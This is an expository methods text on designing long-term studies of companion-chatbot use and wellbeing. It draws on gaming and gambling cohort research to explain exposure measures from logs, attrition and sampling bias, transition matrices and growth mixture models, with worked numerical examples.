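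One way to estimate time spent from message timestamps is to ignore long gaps between messages. Suppose Ana sends messages at 8:00, 8:04 and 8:09 one evening and another at 8:00 the next evening. The first and last timestamps are 24 hours apart, but dropping gaps longer than 10 minutes gives 9 minutes of use. The 10-minute limit is a judgement, and a slow reader or someone who is crying may go longer without typing. Researchers should check that their results hold with other limits.

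Unlike surveys, logs can provide a record of use from before a study began. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used complete account exports from 36 American undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. The students averaged 45 sessions of 13.2 minutes each. A new cohort study can use such exports to recover much of a participant's earlier exposure, except for deleted conversations.

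Even a perfect log cannot show why someone opened the chatbot or how they felt afterwards, so researchers do best to combine logs with surveys. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did this by linking survey answers to accounts and labelling conversations automatically.

### What happened when researchers joined play records to surveys

Gaming researchers have used this combination on a large scale. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) worked with seven game companies, which emailed their players and later supplied the start and end times of their sessions. The 38,935 active players answered questions about their mood and life satisfaction in up to three waves, about two weeks apart. The researchers then estimated whether people who played more than usual for them felt better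 or worse in the following two weeks.

The study found almost no effect. An extra hour of play a day was followed by a rise of 0.03 points in mood on a 13-point scale (plausible range −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points in life satisfaction on an 11-point scale (−0.15 to 0.09). The average player would have to play an estimated 10 more hours a day to notice the change in mood.

This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on the average player, but weaker evidence about slow effects. Vuorre and colleagues chose two-week periods partly because shorter ones would have missed much of occasional gamers' play. They acknowledge that the study could have missed effects that fade sooner or take longer to build up. They also calculated that even if the mood effect kept accumulating, which they considered unrealistic, players would notice it only after 17 weeks. Seventeen weeks is short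 compared with the years some people have already spent with a companion chatbot.

Good records also did not solve the problem of missing players. At most 3% of the invited players took part, and the share of participants who returned for the second wave ranged from 21% to 40% across games. Those who dropped out had been less satisfied with their lives. Playing appeared to improve mood when the researchers assumed that the missing players felt worse than their model predicted, and to harm it when they assumed that those players felt better. The near-zero result therefore depends partly on an untestable assumption about how the missing players felt.

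Why people played mattered more than how long they played. When enjoyment-driven motivation rose by one point on a seven-point scale, life satisfaction was later 0.18 points higher (plausible range 0.08 to 0.32). This effect is also small, but it is a reason to ask users why they talk to a chatbot as well as measure how long they spend on it.

*Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) compared the wellbeing of 703 US adults with records of their play across 150 Nintendo games, over twelve periods ranging from the previous hour to the previous year. It found no significant link for any period, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. More than half of the participants had not played any of these games in the previous two weeks.

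Players who thought that gaming supported the rest of their life reported higher wellbeing, however much they played. But Ballou and colleagues point out that people who feel low may judge their gaming more harshly. The same could happen if researchers asked chatbot users whether the chatbot was good for them.

These participants played on 2.8 platforms on average, so even a full Nintendo record would have missed part of their gaming. The team's next project, *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2025), collected records from Nintendo, Xbox, Steam, iPhones and Android phones for about 2,000 people and surveyed them for 12 weeks. The records ranged from exact sessions on Xbox to daily totals from phone screenshots. The researchers had to merge or remove 87% of the raw Xbox rows, most of which covered less than five minutes. Only 692 of the 2,544 people who qualified had linked more than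 one platform.

In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) used part of this dataset to compare what 555 players reported about their experience, in about 11,000 daily surveys, with what they did next. Players who said that a game had met their psychological needs, such as feeling capable or close to others, were hardly more likely to play in the next 24 hours. A chatbot study should likewise not assume that users who find conversations satisfying will have more of them, or that frequent users find them satisfying.

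### A bank's record of gambling

Surveys still lose people and depend on their honesty. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues (2021), in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, avoided both problems by using anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, which contained the gambling and many of its possible consequences. The data covered up to 6.5 million people over up to seven years, in three samples:

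| Customers | Period | What the researchers studied |
|---|---|---|
| 102,195 | 2018 | Monthly finances and lifestyle |
| 6,515,557 | Gambling in 2013, outcomes from 2014 to 2019 | Unemployment, disability and death |
| 101,151 | 2012 to 2018 | Movement into and out of heavy gambling |

One study of gambling measured exposure as the share of a person's spending that went on gambling, which allowed for £100 being a much bigger loss for some people than for others. In 2018, 43% of customers gambled electronically at least once. Half of these gamblers spent £125 or less over the year, but the average was £1,345 because a few people spent very large amounts. The top tenth each spent over £1,800, or close to 8% of their total spending.

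The researchers compared this share with 31 outcomes. Some were direct, such as missing a loan repayment, and others were indirect, such as spending between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., which showed that someone was awake. They usually measured the outcome one month after the gambling. Without that delay, a link would have appeared automatically, since money lost on a bet cannot also pay for a gym membership. Chatbot studies face the same problem with time, because someone who spends an evening with a chatbot can't spend it with a friend. Measuring contact with friends in a later week would show whether the loss lasts.

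After adjustment for age, gender and income, gambling an extra 10% of spending was associated with a 51.5% higher rate of taking payday loans (1.47% rather than 0.97%). Missed mortgage payments were 97.5% more likely, and spending on social activities was 9% lower.

The heaviest gamblers also died at a higher rate. Among 44-year-old women, the estimated number of deaths over five years was 50 per 10,000 for non-gamblers and 69 per 10,000 for those whose gambling made up 30% of their spending. The bank had no information on causes of death.

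Seven years of records also showed how quickly people can become heavy gamblers. The researchers looked at 2,168 customers whose gambling made up more than 10% of their spending in one quarter of 2015. About half had already gambled heavily three years earlier, but about 7% (150 people) had not gambled at all six months before. Yearly surveys would have recorded these 150 people as non-gamblers and then as heavy gamblers, without capturing the change in between.

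None of this proves that gambling caused the harm. According to the University of Oxford's *Gambling research* press release, Muggleton said that bookmakers may instead target people who are already vulnerable, for example by opening shops in poor neighbourhoods. The analysis of deaths adjusted for age and gender but not for income, and poverty could both shorten lives and make the same bet a larger share of spending.

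The harm may also have come first. A missed payment can't have caused gambling recorded a month earlier, but earlier debts could have started both the gambling and the later missed payments, since people who gamble heavily in one month tend to do so in the next.

The record left out cash bets and payments through services such as PayPal. Muggleton and colleagues also tried to identify divorces and hospital visits from payments but could not. A phone could provide a similar passive record for chatbots by logging time in chatbot apps, calls to other people and use at 3 a.m. This record would miss conversations on a laptop, and it could not show whether a call to a friend was a comfort or a quarrel.

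### Adding up months of exposure

A long record still has to be turned into a number that a researcher can compare with loneliness. Adding up all the hours assumes that an hour last year matters as much as an hour yesterday. Epidemiologists who study medicines often use a more flexible measure called weighted cumulative exposure:

*E*(*t*) = Σ *w*(*t* − *s*) × *d*(*s*)

Here *E*(*t*) is the person's exposure score at time *t*, and *d*(*s*) is the amount of exposure in an earlier or current period *s*, such as the hours of use in one month. The weight *w*(*t* − *s*) sets how much that period still counts after *t* − *s* months. Σ adds up the weighted amounts for all periods.

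Suppose one person uses a chatbot for 10 hours a month for six months, while another uses it for 60 hours in the first month and then stops. Both have a total of 60 hours. Now let the weight be 1 for the current month and halve with each month further back. At month six, the steady user's score is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) = 19.7

The other person's 60 hours are five months old, so their weight is 1/32 and the score is 60/32 = 1.9. Other weights give very different comparisons:

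| How the weight changes | Steady user | User who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60 | 60 |
| Halves every six months | 45.8 | 33.7 |
| Halves every month | 19.7 | 1.9 |
| Doubles every month, from 1/32 to 1 | 19.7 | 60 |

The last row would suit an effect that takes months to appear. For example, someone who neglects friends for one month may not lose them until much later. Weights can also change sign. If recent conversations relieve loneliness and older ones increase it, the two effects can cancel out, which would produce the short-lived benefit.

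Researchers can choose the weights from theory before they see the results. For example, effects on sleep might fade within days and effects on friendships over months. Researchers can also test several sets of weights to see which best predicts the outcome. Ballou and colleagues did a simple version of this in their Nintendo study when they tested twelve periods, each giving equal weight to all play within the period and none to earlier play.

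A third option is to estimate the weights from the data. A researcher could estimate a separate weight for each of the past 24 months. But someone who uses a chatbot heavily in March usually does so in April too, so the researcher can rarely separate the two months' effects. Statisticians therefore usually require the weights to follow a smooth curve and estimate its shape. Whichever method researchers use, if they try many curves, one will probably fit well by chance, so they should test the best-fitting curve on people who were not in the data used to choose it.

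Researchers can estimate how to weight past use only if people's histories differ in timing as well as amount. Among people who have all used a chatbot at a steady rate for the same length of time, doubling the monthly hours doubles the score under every set of weights, so researchers couldn't tell which set is right, however much data they had. People who start suddenly, take long breaks or stop are the most informative, and a study that follows only current users loses many of them.

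A researcher can include the chatbot's own behaviour in each period's exposure by multiplying hours by dose, such as a relationship-seeking score. If Ben's 30 hours in April had a score of 4 and his 30 hours in May had a score of 6, his monthly exposures would be 120 and 180. This assumes that two hours at 6 have the same effect as three hours at 4, which may be wrong. The formula only adds up exposure, so to model a threshold effect, the researcher would also have to let loneliness stay level until the score reached some value and rise after that.

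## What did gambling studies learn by following people for years?

Gambling researchers have surveyed the same people repeatedly for five years or more, and in one cohort for decades. They found that most gambling problems come and go, but a small group of people has problems throughout.

### Two studies of several thousand adults

*A Six-Year Longitudinal Study of Gambling and Problem Gambling in Massachusetts* (Williams, Volberg and colleagues, 2021), known as MAGIC, followed 3,139 adults through five waves between 2013 and 2019. The state's gambling regulator paid for the study because Massachusetts was about to open its first casinos. In each wave, the researchers used people's answers about the previous 12 months to sort them into non-gamblers, recreational gamblers, at-risk gamblers with milder signs of trouble, and problem gamblers. Problem gamblers had to show both impaired control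 over gambling and significant harm from it.

Robert Williams also worked on an earlier study, *Quinte Longitudinal Study of Gambling and Problem Gambling* (Williams, Hann and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 4,121 adults in the Quinte region of Ontario every year from 2006 to 2011. The researchers had planned to measure the effects of a new racetrack with slot machines, but it was never built, so they studied how gambling problems start and end instead. Of the participants still able to take part, 93.9% completed the fifth wave, compared with 79.7% in MAGIC.

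Problem gambling is rare, so a random sample contains few cases. MAGIC's first wave surveyed 9,578 adults, only 133 of whom were problem gamblers. The researchers planned to invite about half of these adults to continue, and a random half would have included about 67 problem gamblers. So they invited all 133, every at-risk gambler, everyone who gambled weekly or spent at least $1,200 a year, recent military veterans, and a random third of everyone else. Choosing more people from a group than its share of the population would give is called over-sampling. In Quinte, about a quarter of the participants came from a separate search for people who gambled more or planned to visit the new racetrack.

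A study that over-samples one group gives misleading averages unless researchers weight the answers. Suppose a survey of 10,000 chatbot users finds 200 with problematic use, whose average loneliness score is 60. The other 9,800 average 40, so the overall average is 40.4. The researchers then follow all 200 but only one in ten of the others, or 980 people. The unweighted average in this sample is 43.4, but counting each of the 980 ten times brings it back to 40.4. A random sample of the same size would not need weights, but it would include only about 24 people with problematic use.

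Weighting can correct an unrepresentative sample only if researchers know each person's chance of selection. *Study protocol* (Challet-Bouju, Hardouin et al., 2014) describes a study that recruited 628 French gamblers in gambling venues and clinics and through the press. Problem gamblers made up 59.2% of the sample, compared with 0.3% in a national survey. This high share makes it easier to observe problems starting and stopping, but researchers cannot use the sample to estimate how common problems are, because nobody knows how likely each gambler was to join.

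### How long did the problems last?

In MAGIC, 2,087 people completed all five waves, and 167 of them were problem gamblers at least once. About half of these (50.3%) were problem gamblers in only one wave, and 6.0% were in all five. Some problems that looked short may have continued after the study ended, since about 20 people first became problem gamblers in the last wave.

Of the 262 people who were at risk in the first wave, 19.5% later became problem gamblers, compared with 14.7% of at-risk gamblers in the Quinte study. In both studies, at-risk gamblers went back to recreational gambling more often than they became problem gamblers, so most were not in the early stage of a worsening problem.

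A transition matrix summarises these movements. Each row below shows where the people in one group were at the next wave, averaged over MAGIC's four intervals:

| Group in one wave | Non-gambler next | Recreational next | At-risk next | Problem next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-gambler | 65.0% | 33.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Recreational | 6.2% | 84.5% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| At-risk | 1.1% | 47.9% | 41.8% | 9.2% |
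| Problem | 1.9% | 17.0% | 29.7% | 51.4% |

Multiplying the number of people in each group by the last column predicts how many problem gamblers there will be in the next wave. Starting from wave 4:

| Group in wave 4 | People | Chance of being a problem gambler next | Expected problem gamblers in wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-gambler | 260 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Recreational | 1,526 | 0.9% | 14 |
| At-risk | 222 | 9.2% | 20 |
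| Problem | 79 | 51.4% | 41 |
| Total | 2,087 | | 76 |

The expected number of people in the problem group falls only from 79 to 76, and the actual number in wave 5 was 77. But in the calculation, 38 people leave the group and 35 join it. Two separate surveys would have found a nearly constant rate, and a reader could easily have assumed the same people had gambling problems both times.

The same thing happened in Iceland. *Economic Recession Affects Gambling Participation But Not Problematic Gambling* (Olason, Hayer and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,531 people surveyed in 2007 and again in 2011. The share with gambling problems was 1.2% in 2007 and 1.1% in 2011, but only 5 of the 18 people with problems in 2007 still had them in 2011. Another 12 had problems in 2011 but not in 2007.

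### Does a person's history matter?

The matrix is a first-order Markov model, which means that everyone in a group has the same chance of staying in it, whatever their past. Of the 52 people who were problem gamblers in MAGIC's first wave, 10 were problem gamblers in every wave. If the past made no difference, the expected number would be about 4, because a problem gambler's chance of remaining one for four more waves would be 0.514⁴, or 7%.

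Williams and colleagues also calculated the chances using people's status in two consecutive waves:

| Earlier wave | Current wave | Chance of being a problem gambler next |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational | Recreational | 0.5% |
| Problem | Recreational | 19.4% |
| At-risk | At-risk | 8.7% |
| Problem | At-risk | 36.5% |
| Recreational | Problem | 34.2% |
| Problem | Problem | 67.4% |

A single survey would put the people in the first two rows in the same group, although their risks were very different. Some of these percentages come from few people (the 19.4% is 6 out of 31), but the differences are large.

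The table fits two explanations. The effect could be cumulative, so that a longer period of problem gambling makes it harder to stop, for example because debts build up. Or some people may have been more vulnerable from the start, so that those who remain problem gamblers for two waves are mostly the vulnerable ones.

Measurement error can also produce such a pattern. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 people have a gambling problem, and that nobody develops or recovers from one during the study. A questionnaire detects 80% of the problems each time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 34 people in the first wave and only 19 of them (57%) again in the second, close to MAGIC's 51%. People flagged twice would also be much more likely to be flagged a third time than people flagged once. Some of the turnover in MAGIC may therefore be error. A chatbot study would need another source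 of evidence, such as reports from friends, to estimate how much of its own turnover is error.

Relapse was common in both studies. Of 27 people in MAGIC who had recovered by the second wave, 9 later became problem gamblers again. In Quinte, about a quarter of those who recovered relapsed in the following year, and 40% did so within three years.

Williams and colleagues also describe most problem gamblers in MAGIC's last two waves (60.8% and 74.0%) as relapsed rather than new. These figures appear to include people who had never stopped, because the equivalent figure for wave 2 is 39.1% (25 people), and nobody could have recovered and relapsed by then. The transition counts include 151 moves into problem gambling. Of the 167 people who were problem gamblers in at least one wave, 52 already were in the first, so 115 of the moves were first-time and only 36 were relapses. Although most problem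 gamblers in the last two waves had been recorded as such before, most had not relapsed during the study.

### What surveys miss when they are years apart

The Dunedin study in New Zealand has followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973 since early childhood, and 94% of those still alive took part at age 45. *Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort* (Slutske, Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues, 2023) analysed their answers to questions about gambling problems at ages 21, 32 and 45. Of the people who had problems, including mild ones, at any of these ages, 78.4% had them at only one, which the researchers called a single episode.

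Each survey covered only the past year, so together they covered 3 of the 25 years between ages 20 and 45. Someone with separate problems at 21, 25 and 40 would count as having one episode, as would someone with one long problem from 28 to 36. Someone who had problems from 22 to 30 would not appear at all. When Slutske and colleagues added participants' answers to a single question asked at other ages, including 26 and 38, the share with just one episode fell to 72%. The extra question also changed the definition slightly, but one would expect a fall if the longer gaps had hidden some episodes.

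### When participants leave

Losing the worst-affected users can make a harmful chatbot appear beneficial. Suppose 1,000 users join a study, 900 with a loneliness score of 40 and 100 with a score of 70. Everyone becomes one point lonelier over the year, but 90 of the first group and 60 of the second stop answering:

| | Average at the start | Average after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | 43.0 | 44.0 |
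| The 850 who stayed | 41.4 | 42.4 |

A researcher who compared the average score of everyone at the start (43.0) with that of the people who answered at the end (42.4) would conclude that loneliness had fallen, although every user had become lonelier. Comparing the 850 who stayed with their own earlier scores gives the correct rise of one point. But that result would be wrong for the whole group if the people who left had changed by a different amount. If the 60 lonelier people who left had become 10 points lonelier instead of one, the true average rise would be 1.5 points, but the people who stayed would still show a rise of one.

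Researchers usually begin by comparing people who drop out with those who stay. In the Quinte study, Williams and colleagues tested whether 12 characteristics from the first wave predicted who would miss the last one. Only being unmarried, male or in poorer health did, and problem gambling did not. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't show what happened to people after their last survey. *Impact of Gambling on the Internet on Middle-Term and Long-Term Recovery* followed 235 patients with gambling disorder and lost about 70% of them within two years. Those who left had started with no more severe a disorder than those who stayed, but some may have left because they had recovered and others because they had relapsed.

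Weights can correct for differences that researchers have measured. In the loneliness example, 40 of the 100 lonelier users stayed, so each of those 40 would count 2.5 times. Each user who stayed in the other group would count 1.11 times. The weighted average after a year is then 44.0, which is correct. But if the lonelier users who left had worsened by 10 points, the weighted average would still be 44.0, while the true average would be 44.5.

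Another method, multiple imputation, fills in each missing answer with several plausible values based on the person's other answers, and the spread between these values shows some of the uncertainty. *Gender differences in the prospective association between maternal alcohol consumption trajectories* describes a cohort that lost 50.5% of its participants before a survey about gambling. Imputation gave similar results to the main analysis, which the researchers took as a sign that selection bias did not explain their findings. That conclusion is too strong, because standard imputation, like weighting, assumes that people who left resemble those who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics.

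*When does attrition lead to biased estimates of alcohol consumption?* (Keyes, Jager and colleagues, 2020) recommends adding a bias analysis, which tests how different the people who dropped out would have to be from those who stayed to change the result. Suppose 850 people stayed in a study and improved by an average of one point, while 150 dropped out. Those who dropped out would have to have worsened by an average of about 5.7 points to cancel the improvement. Readers can then judge whether a decline that large is plausible.

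Better still, researchers could offer the leavers a two-minute survey about loneliness and why they stopped. If they choose 50 of the 150 leavers at random and all 50 answer, each response can represent three leavers. People who stop using the chatbot should also stay in the study, since some may have quit because it was harming them. Leavers can also come back. *Severe neonatal complications and long-term health-related quality of life* reports on a Dutch cohort that had data from 314 people at age 28 but 370 at age 35, after researchers traced participants again.

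Quinte kept so many participants partly by paying them for each survey and collecting contact details for two people who would know where to find them. It also had a local office staffed by retired residents, who received a bonus for meeting retention targets. About two-thirds of participants needed only one invitation each year, so the staff could concentrate on the rest.

High retention can also mean that only committed people joined in the first place. Williams and colleagues list recruitment and retention rates for five earlier gambling cohorts. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the share of eligible people who joined and stayed to the end:

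| Cohort | Joined | Stayed to the last wave | Joined and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinte, Ontario | 21% | 94% | 20% |
| Alberta (adults) | 5% | 76% | 4% |
| Sweden | 55% | 44% | 24% |
| Victoria, Australia | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| New Zealand | 64% | 46% | 29% |

By this measure, the New Zealand study did better than the Quinte study, even though it lost more than half of its participants. Researchers can compare people who dropped out early with those who stayed, but they usually know very little about people who never joined.

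### How to design a chatbot cohort

Each wave's questions should cover the time since the previous wave. MAGIC asked about the past 12 months, but a lack of money delayed the fourth wave until two years after the third, so about a year went unrecorded. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so a chatbot study that used it once a year would cover only 2 weeks out of 52. Some people in the bank records became heavy gamblers within six months, so the short surveys between the full ones should come about once a month.

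The timing and wording of surveys matter too. In MAGIC, at least 95% of participants in the relevant wave answered before each casino opened, which made it easier to compare gambling before and after. A chatbot developer could similarly time surveys around a planned update. But MAGIC also changed some questions. Reported participation in daily lotteries rose from 20.0% to 35.2% when the survey began naming all four games, while revenue from them rose by only about 5%.

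A rare harm requires a large sample. If 2% of daily users develop problematic use within a year, researchers who want to observe 100 new cases need 5,000 users who stay for the year, or 6,250 at the start if a fifth leave. In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, only 4% of adults used AI for company every day, so finding 6,250 daily users at random would mean screening about 156,000 adults. If a fifth of users have a 6% risk and the rest have a 1% risk, over-sampling the high-risk fifth to make up half the sample reduces the number needed at the start to about 3,600. But even large over-sampled studies produce few cases. Quinte identified 277 problem gamblers over five years, and the Alberta study identified 94 among 1,372 adults.

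Ideally, a study should begin before people start using chatbots. The Dunedin researchers had measured their participants as children, long before any of them had gambling problems. Adults with a history of gambling problems had more criminal convictions, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Slutske and colleagues adjusted for childhood differences. These adults also had less education and worse credit ratings, and those differences shrank after the adjustment but remained. If the study had begun in adulthood, the researchers might have attributed all of these differences to gambling.

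The drawback of recruiting people before they use a chatbot is that most of them will never be harmed by one. In MAGIC, only 5 of the 302 people who were non-gamblers in the first wave later became problem gamblers. It would be cheaper to recruit people on the day they sign up for a chatbot, but many may sign up at a low point, such as after a break-up, and would have felt better a few months later anyway. Researchers would need a loneliness score from before the break-up to tell whether the chatbot had helped or the user had returned to normal without it.

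## How are growth trajectories estimated, and what have they shown in gaming?

The gambling studies sorted people into categories at each wave, which hides change within a category. A gambler whose problems grew slightly every year could count as "at risk" in all five waves. Gaming researchers often use each person's score instead and estimate its trajectory.

### One line for each person

The simplest growth curve is a straight line:

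*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*i*)*t* + error

Here *y*(*i*, *t*) is the score of person *i* at time *t*, *a*(*i*) is that person's starting level, and *b*(*i*) is the slope, or how fast the score changes. The error is the distance between a score and the line, which may come from a bad night or a careless answer. Suppose a chatbot user scores 40, 43, 42 and 47 for loneliness in four yearly surveys. The best-fitting line starts at 40 and rises by 2 points a year, which leaves errors of 0, 1, −2 and 1.

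The model fits everyone's lines together and estimates the average starting level and slope, and how widely people vary around them. If paths curve, researchers can add a term for *t*². Herle, Micali and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data*, recommend using the real time of each measurement instead of the wave number. In the Massachusetts gambling study, for example, the fourth wave came two years after the third, so using wave numbers would make change in that interval look twice as fast as it was.

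A growth curve can describe the average path well. *Internet Gaming Disorder in Early Adolescents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 316 Chinese pupils four times over three years, beginning in the sixth grade. On average, their symptoms of gaming disorder increased, but more slowly over time.

### When the average hides the people who get worse

Suppose that 10% of chatbot users become lonelier by 2 points a year, while the other 90% improve by 0.22 points a year:

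| Group | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening (10%) | 40.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| Improving slightly (90%) | 40.0 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Everyone | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The average changes by 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.002 points a year, which no survey could detect. An ordinary growth curve model would show that slopes differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.67. But such models usually assume that slopes follow a bell curve, and on a bell curve this wide only about 1 person in 740 would worsen by 2 points a year or more, compared with 1 in 10 in this example.

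In *Gaming disorder symptoms and psychiatric comorbidity from adolescence to early adulthood*, Savander, Olofsdotter and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in Sweden, where they surveyed young people at about ages 14, 17, 20 and 23. The average symptom score fell from 6.6 to 3.2 out of 60, but 4.3% of participants began near the cut-off for problematic gaming and had passed it by the last survey.

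To find such people, researchers use a growth mixture model, which assumes that the population contains several groups, each with its own average curve:

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*<sub>*c*</sub>(*i*) + *b*<sub>*c*</sub>(*i*)*t* + error, for a person in group *c*

People in the same group can have different starting levels and slopes, which vary around the group's average. Researchers don't know in advance who belongs to which group, so the model estimates each group's curve and size, along with each person's probability of belonging to each group.

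These chances depend on group size and the person's scores. Suppose the measured slopes in each group of the example have a standard deviation of 0.6, and one user's slope is 1.2. That is closer to the worsening group's average of 2 than to the other group's −0.22, but the user has only a 43% chance of belonging to the worsening group because the other group is nine times as large. Researchers who put everyone in their most likely group would count this user as improving.

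A simpler method, latent class growth analysis, assumes that everyone in a group follows exactly the same path and that any departure from it is random error. It is easier to fit to small samples, but Herle and colleagues warn that it tends to need extra groups to represent ordinary differences between people.

### Choosing the number of groups

Researchers have to tell the software how many groups to look for, so they try one, two, three and so on, and compare the results. Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2021) did this with latent class growth analysis in *The course of problematic social media use in young adolescents*. They surveyed 1,419 Dutch pupils, aged about 12 at the start, in up to four yearly waves, asking how often they used social media and which of nine symptoms of problematic use they had.

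| Number of groups | BIC (lower is better) | Clarity of assignment | Pupils in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,439 | – | 1,419 |
| 2 | 23,589 | 0.72 | 691 |
| 3 | 23,082 | 0.71 | 387 |
| 4 | 22,868 | 0.72 | 224 |
| 5 | 22,807 | 0.67 | 238 |
| 6 | 22,780 | 0.67 | 139 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how well a model fits the data and penalizes complexity. It equals *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*), where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* is the number of people, and *L* is how probable the model makes the observed data. Lower values are better. Going from four groups to five added 7 quantities, which increased the penalty by 7 × ln(1,419) = 51 points, but the BIC still improved by 62.

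Entropy measures how clearly the model assigns people to groups. It is 1 if every assignment is certain and close to 0 if the assignments are little better than guesses. Researchers also test whether adding a group improves the fit by more than chance would, and they consider whether the groups make sense. Many avoid groups with less than 5% of the sample because such small groups may not appear in another sample.

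These criteria often support different numbers of groups. Boer and colleagues tried up to six groups, and the BIC was best with six. They chose four because, with five or six, clarity fell below 0.70 and the BIC improved only slightly. For Savander and colleagues, five groups fitted somewhat better, but they chose three because some of the five were too small. Researchers therefore partly decide how many groups a published study reports.

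### What happened to the gamers who got worse

Coyne, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Pathological video game symptoms from adolescence to emerging adulthood*, surveyed 385 adolescents once a year for six years, starting at about age 15. A much larger study took place in the Chinese city of Zigong, where Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory of internet gaming disorder among Chinese adolescents*, recruited 16,833 gamers from 76 schools. Their average age was 13 at the first of three yearly waves. Savander and colleagues had usable data on 1,721 people. All three studies grouped participants by the path of their gaming disorder symptoms:

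| Study | Low symptoms | Moderate and steady | Rising | High at first, then falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyne and colleagues | 72% | 18% | 10% (about 39 people) | – |
| Peng and colleagues | 73.0% | 19.5% | 3.0% (about 505 people) | 4.5% |
| Savander and colleagues | 83.4% | 12.3% | 4.3% (74 people) | – |

In the study by Coyne and colleagues, the rising group and the steady group both started with moderate symptoms, so they would have been hard to tell apart in a single survey at age 15. Six years later, the rising group had more depression, anxiety, aggression and shyness than the low group, even after the researchers adjusted for the starting levels of many of these problems. According to Iowa State University's *Risk of gaming addiction increases for small, but significant number as teens* (2020), the rising group had not differed from the others at the start. By the end, its members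 were still as financially stable as other gamers.

The Zigong results also suggest that the direction of change matters more than the starting level. Gamers whose moderate symptoms rose had worse mental health in the last survey than those whose symptoms stayed low. Gamers who started with high symptoms and improved differed little from the low group in most respects, after adjustment for how they had been at the start. A school that used only the first survey to decide whom to help would have focused on the gamers who were about to improve. But some of that improvement may be measurement error, since people with unusually high scores in one survey tend to score closer to average in the next.

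The Swedish results are less clear because the rising group was small. Its members had about three times the odds of reporting an ADHD diagnosis (plausible range 1.1 to 8.4). For depression, the odds were 1.4 times as high (0.5 to 4.2), a range compatible with no difference or a large one.

Group size may also explain why researchers disagree about who is at risk. Coyne and colleagues found that boys were more likely to be in the rising group, but Iowa State University reports that the team found no clear warning sign. Peng and colleagues, whose rising group was about thirteen times as large, found several predictors of worsening symptoms, including longer gaming time, anxiety, poor sleep and hyperactivity.

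None of these studies shows that gaming caused the depression. Douglas Gentile, who worked on the study with Coyne, suggested that some teenagers "retreat into gaming" when life becomes turbulent.

Boys and girls can also follow different paths. In *Adolescent gamers*, van Nierop, Wijsbroek and colleagues (2026) applied growth mixture models to four waves of data on 1,331 Dutch adolescents. They found four groups of boys, whose gaming was steadily low, steadily high, rising or falling. They found only two groups of girls, whose gaming was steadily low or falling. Most adolescents of both sexes were in the steadily low groups and were doing well.

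Falling use was not always a good sign. Boys whose gaming fell had started with lower life satisfaction and weaker social skills, and girls whose gaming fell lost self-esteem faster than other girls. A chatbot developer should therefore not assume that users who gradually leave are recovering, since some may be withdrawing from other things too.

### Frequent use and problems on separate paths

Because Boer and colleagues tracked how often pupils used social media as well as their symptoms, their four groups form a square:

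| | Few symptoms | More symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | 37.1% | 24.7% |
| Average or low use | 22.4% | 15.8% |

The largest group used social media often and had few symptoms, much like the engaged gamers in earlier studies. Of the pupils in the two groups with more symptoms, 39% used social media only about as often as average. These average users tended to have trouble making close friends, while the frequent users with more symptoms tended to be impulsive and inattentive. If chatbot users are similar, a warning system based on hours would miss many people who struggle to control their use, and those people may also have few friends.

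Boer and colleagues called symptoms in both groups on the right "high", but these pupils began with an average of only 2.0 or 2.4 of the nine symptoms. No group started low and then developed problems. Boer and colleagues suggest that problems may begin before age 12, in which case the study started too late to observe their onset.

Missing data also make the later part of these paths uncertain. Only 35% of the pupils took part in the fourth wave. Pupils in pre-vocational education, who reported more symptoms, made up 61% of participants in the first wave and 20% in the last, mostly because whole schools or classes left the study. The model uses everyone's available answers, but it relies on the same assumption about people who drop out as weighting and imputation do.

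### Can the model find groups that do not exist?

A growth mixture model can divide people into groups even when they all come from one population. The statisticians Bauer and Curran described three ways this can happen, according to *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020). The scores may not follow a bell curve, the model may have the wrong structure, or the model may assume a straight-line relationship between variables when the relationship is curved.

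The first problem is especially likely with symptom scores. Most people have few symptoms and a few have many, so the scores bunch at the low end and have a long tail. One bell curve fits this shape badly. The software gets a better fit with two, a tall one for the bunch and a wide one for the tail, and so reports two groups.

Gaming scores have this lopsided shape. Possible scores on the Zigong questionnaire range from 9 to 45. Participants who stayed in the study started with an average of 16.2 and a standard deviation of 6.5, according to supplementary tables by Peng and colleagues. Scores could therefore fall at most about 1.1 standard deviations below the average, but as much as 4.4 above it. This skew does not prove that the rising group was an artefact, but a good model fit alone cannot rule that out.

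Researchers can use a model that allows for lopsided scores. Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated thousands of datasets that each contained a single group, some with bell-shaped scores and others with lopsided ones. Only one of the models they compared, which allowed for both lopsidedness and long tails, wrongly found a second group less than 5% of the time under every condition. Boer and colleagues instead handled lopsided scores by treating symptoms as counts.

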